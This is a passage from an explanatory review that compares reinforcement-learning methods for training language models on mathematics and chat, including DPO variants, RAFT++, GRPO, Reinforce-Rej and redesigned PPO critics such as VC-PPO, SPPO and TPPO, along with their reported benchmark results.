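The best recent evidence for Dong's approach comes from Meta. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO, online DPO (which uses new responses at every step) and GRPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval-2, with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary DPO scored 39.4, online DPO 62.8 and GRPO 59.1. GRPO beat online DPO on Arena-Hard, 54.3 to 50.4. On 500 mathematics problems, ordinary DPO solved 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. The DPO loss can therefore work well when answers are simply right or wrong, so the loss alone is less likely to explain the poor programming results in Xu and colleagues' study.

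Training may not need new responses at every step. When Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the model that wrote the responses once every 100 updates, the trained model solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems. Chat training was too unstable at that interval, so they refreshed the model every 5 or 10 updates instead. Dong's recipe makes around 300 updates per round, so these results support its use of periodic refreshes more than they support such a long interval between them.

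Lanchantin and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that DPO is stable. They report that DPO training frequently diverged without warning until they changed an optimiser setting. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed, as Dong's recipe does, sometimes caused response length and performance to collapse. They also didn't run PPO, so matching GRPO shows that DPO matches PPO only if GRPO matches PPO too.

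Ivison and colleagues agree that ordinary DPO takes less computing and engineering effort than PPO. Iteration loses some of this advantage because it brings back text generation and the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates online DPO as intermediate in complexity because it needs a reward model but no critic. As with RAFT, however, a small team can run the steps one after another to save memory.

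### Who took it up?

Dong and colleagues released the code, data and models from *RLHF Workflow*, much of it under the name RLHFlow. The release covers the whole process, including the instruction data and fine-tuned starting model, so another group can repeat the experiment or replace a single part. They updated the instruction data and starting model in November 2024, and later added an optional loss to the code that encourages exploration.

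Shi and colleagues used the recipe as a research baseline, not to build a product. They say they followed the practice of Dong and colleagues, among others, when training online DPO for their 2026 experiments.

Iterative DPO has spread more widely, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents best-and-worst pairing as the standard procedure. Dong's group can't take sole credit for that, since Xiong and colleagues describe concurrent work by the company Snorkel and by Yuan and colleagues, and *RLHF Workflow* lists several earlier papers that build pairs in a similar way. The group's more distinctive contribution was a public, reproducible version of a process that Meta and Anthropic had described without fully releasing their data and training details.

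## Can Reinforce without a critic replace PPO?

Dong's third replacement keeps the policy gradient and leaves out the critic. By 2025 his group had moved from chat to mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The best-known method without a critic in this setting is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

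### Four answers to one problem

GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The group's rewards indicate how hard the problem is, which PPO needs a critic to estimate.

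RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues favoured, subtracts the average reward of the other three responses and doesn't divide by anything. Its advantages here are 2 and −0.67, in the same three-to-one ratio, so on a single prompt it differs from GRPO only in scale.

Dong's group added two methods of its own. RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, as RAFT does, but adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Reinforce-Rej is plain Reinforce with a filter that discards any prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table shows the weight each method gives to an answer before any clipping.

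| Method | One right, three wrong | Four wrong | Four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Reinforce | 1 for the right answer, −1 for each wrong one | −1 each | 1 each |
| RAFT++ | 1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 each |
| GRPO | 1.73 for the right answer, −0.58 for each wrong one | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 1 for the right answer, −1 for each wrong one | 0 | 0 |

When all four answers are wrong, plain Reinforce lowers the probability of every token in them, including any sensible steps, and gives the model no example of what to write instead. GRPO makes no update, because each reward equals the mean. Plain Reinforce has this problem because it scores wrong answers as −1. If they scored 0, it would train only on right answers, much like RAFT.

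### The 2025 comparison with PPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues trained two open models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. They tested the models on three sets of math problems and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem. They left out AIME 2024, a popular test from an American competition, because it has only 30 problems and gave very noisy results.

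The first version of the paper, from April 2025, and a later revision give different scores. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, revised | LLaMA-3.2-3B, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | – | 14.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 52.3 | 26.3 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 56.1 | 27.5 |
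| Plain Reinforce | 52.9 | – | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | – | 56.4 | – |

GRPO and RAFT++ beat PPO in both versions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. RAFT++'s lead on the Qwen model grew from 0.7 points in the first version to 3.6 in the revision, because its score rose by 3.6 points and PPO's by only 0.7. The first version doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Its PPO runs mostly used the settings recommended by verl, an open-source training toolkit, so this is again a comparison with PPO as a newcomer would run it.

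Dropping the critic is not enough by itself to match PPO. On the LLaMA model, plain Reinforce scored 3.6 points below PPO in the first version and still trailed it 24.2 to 26.9 in the revised one.

A much cruder substitute for the critic had worked for chat and summarisation. Ahmadian and colleagues sampled one response per prompt and used the running average of all past rewards as the baseline. On summarisation, this version of Reinforce beat the reference answers 70.7% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On HH-RLHF with a Pythia model, the figures were 37.9% for Reinforce and 29.2% for PPO.

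### Does GRPO work because it ignores hopeless prompts?

Xiong and colleagues changed one component at a time on the LLaMA model to find out why GRPO outperforms plain Reinforce. Removing the prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest gain. Removing those with only right answers did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing once both kinds of prompt were removed. They concluded that GRPO works mainly because it ignores prompts with only wrong answers.

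This evidence is limited to training reward on one small model, and one result fits the explanation badly. Subtracting the group's mean reward and changing nothing else did not improve the training reward, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. But subtracting the mean already gives zero weight to a prompt's answers when all four are wrong. If ignoring such prompts were the whole explanation, this version should have improved too. The size of the updates may explain the difference, since a discarded prompt no longer counts in the batch average while a prompt with zero weight may still dilute it, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of ignoring the prompts.

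*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) also tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from the prompts it effectively selects. If so, rejection-sampling fine-tuning should catch up when it trains on those prompts. Chaudhry trained with both methods on 73 problems that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. GRPO then solved 77.8% of the test problems and rejection sampling 66.9%. Selecting the prompts did not help rejection sampling, which had scored 69.6% after training on the unfiltered set.

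Chaudhry registered the 10.9-point comparison before training. Two further comparisons, added after seeing the test results, put GRPO ahead by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones. Rejection sampling got 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a single published recipe.

But the setting is very narrow. Chaudhry trained one 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on at most 100 artificial counting problems, with three runs per method. Rejection sampling drew all its answers once, from the starting model, whereas Dong's method depends on drawing new ones. When Chaudhry repeated the process for three rounds, accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the largest gap, but GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. The result is good evidence against a single round of rejection sampling, but little evidence about RAFT++, which samples from the current model throughout and had far more problems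 to learn from.

It also suggests a weakness in keeping every right answer. In Chaudhry's mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for training came from hard problems, because the model rarely solved them. Most of GRPO's improvement there came from those problems.

### Why RAFT++ slows down, and why clipping stays

In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s policy entropy had fallen much more quickly. They argue that a model trained only on its successes soon stops trying different lines of reasoning, and that training on wrong answers too, as GRPO does, helps preserve variety.

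They tested this by raising the clip's upper limit. Normally a token's probability can rise by 20% before the current batch stops pushing it up. They changed that to 28% and left the lower limit alone, a technique from DAPO, a GRPO variant. A token with a probability of 0.010 could then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Over many batches, this gives the probabilities of unlikely tokens more room to grow. Entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports the link between entropy and the slowdown, but also shows that training on wrong answers isn't the only way to maintain exploration.

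Clipping also mattered. On the Qwen model in the first version, adding both the probability ratio and clipping raised RAFT's score from 49.9% to 52.5%, but adding the ratio alone lowered it.

Ahmadian and colleagues had found clipping unnecessary, but they trained on chat and summarisation with a context of 512 tokens, and their policy changed little between updates. Xiong's group allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Clipping may become important only when a policy changes more.

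### Can a better critic rescue PPO?

The most direct defence of PPO came out a month before the *Minimalist* paper. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trace PPO's failure on long written-out reasoning to two faults in the critic.

The first fault comes from the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts a higher reward as the text grows, so every token seems to be an improvement. These false gains add up most for the earliest tokens, and training then favours short responses. The language model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

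The second fault comes from $\lambda$, the setting that mixes the critic's predictions into the advantage. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the contribution of the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token back from the end of the answer. Only 0.6% is left 100 tokens back, so the critic learns almost nothing about the early part of a long answer.

Their version, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ to train the critic and a lower value to train the policy. On AIME problems with an 8,000-token context, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. With 16,000 tokens, it scored 38.9% with GRPO and 48.8% with VC-PPO, though the two methods were nearly level on science questions and programming.

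The same experiments weaken the argument that critics are useless for text. With the improved critic, VC-PPO scored 41.9% when the policy used $\lambda = 0.99$ and 29.4% when it used $\lambda = 1$, which ignores the critic's later predictions. Ahmadian's group had found $\lambda = 1$ best on short chat responses. But the experiments also support Dong's complaint about tuning. In a separate test, AIME scores were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% when the critic was trained beforehand for 50, 100 and 150 steps, respectively.

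Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, used a much simpler critic, which takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance that the model will solve the problem. If it predicts 0.25, a right answer (scored 1) gets an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one (scored 0) gets −0.25, the same three-to-one proportion as in the GRPO example. Every token again shares one advantage, but the model needs to write only one answer per problem. Training was 5.9 times as fast as GRPO, and a 1.5-billion-parameter critic was enough for a 7-billion-parameter policy. *SPPO* supports keeping a critic, but its method gives up PPO's attempt to estimate a separate advantage for each token and is close to Reinforce with a learned baseline and clipping.

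*TPPO*, by a different group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tried to improve those token-by-token judgements. They estimated how the chance of success changed during an answer by having the model complete it many times from different points. An ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50% of the time early in training and 46% later, no better than chance. TPPO's critic instead outputs an adjustment to the log-odds of success at each token and adds these up. From an even chance, an adjustment of 1 raises the predicted probability to 73%, and a further adjustment of −2 lowers it to 27%.

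The next table gives average accuracy on the mathematics tests in each paper. Scores from different papers aren't comparable because the tests differ.

| Redesigned method and model | Ordinary PPO | GRPO | Redesigned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO, 32B, 8,000-token context | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| SPPO, 1.5B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| SPPO, 7B | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| TPPO, 4B | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
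| TPPO, 8B | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

GRPO beat ordinary PPO in every row, usually by a small margin. Because these results come from papers by people who wanted to improve PPO, they support Dong's position better than his group's own comparison does.

The redesigned critics did even better, but their advantage doesn't always hold in other experiments. In the TPPO team's experiments, SPPO scored 35.6% to GRPO's 35.4% on the smaller model and 38.0% to 38.5% on the larger one. VAPO, another redesign of PPO for long reasoning, scored below GRPO on both models.

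TPPO's lead of six to seven points over GRPO is the strongest evidence here that a critic can be worth training. It is less clear why TPPO's critic helps so much, since it was only slightly better than chance at predicting the direction of change. When the team trained it and an ordinary critic on answers from the same fixed policy, with the same loss, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary one 50.7%.

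### From discarding hard prompts to sampling them more

Dong's group soon revised its advice about prompts with only wrong answers. In October, *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which lists Dong among its equal first authors, criticised the filtering the group had recommended in April, because discarding such a prompt wastes the answers already generated, and a model that keeps discarding it never learns to solve the problem.

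Many of these prompts are solvable, but four attempts are often too few. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, four attempts will all fail 66% of the time. On one set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 26.5% of the time with one attempt, but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

Reinforce-Ada spends more attempts on hard prompts. Its main version changes the objective from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $\log p$, whose gradient gives each prompt an extra weight of $1/p$. A prompt with a 10% success rate then counts five times as much as one with a 50% rate. To apply this weighting, the method can either keep sampling until the model has produced a set number of right answers, or estimate $p$ in advance and allocate attempts accordingly. The team reports that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same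 total sampling.

One way to estimate $p$ is with a small value network that predicts the success rate from the prompt. This network is nearly the same as the critic in SPPO, but here its prediction is used to set how many answers to draw. Dong's group therefore found a use for a simpler critic after arguing for removing the critic.

### How much of the change is due to DeepSeek?

DeepSeek published GRPO more than a year before the *Minimalist* paper, and GRPO became famous through the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the many attempts to reproduce that model. DeepSeek had disclosed that it used GRPO and rule-based rewards, but not its training data or full settings, so other teams tried variants of both GRPO and PPO.

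Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to DeepSeek-R1 and question whether its adoption reflects any inherent advantage or just continuity with DeepSeek's earlier work. They were trying to explain a change that was already under way. The filter in Reinforce-Rej also had a recent precedent, since DAPO, released a month earlier, dropped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

In October 2026 Chaudhry described GRPO as the usual way to train with verifiable rewards. Chaudhry used the GRPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library, with DAPO's way of averaging the loss over tokens. PPO also remains in use. The SPPO team ran PPO, GRPO and RLOO in verl, and the TPPO team trained with Slime, another open framework. These examples show that open tools support both approaches and that GRPO is a common default in research, but not which method the developers of the strongest open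 models prefer.

The group of Dong's co-author Tong Zhang also chose GRPO for *PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used it in verl to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prove physics theorems, and tried one round of RAFT for comparison. Given 16 attempts at each of 250 test theorems, the starting model proved 85, the RAFT model 89 and the GRPO model 91.
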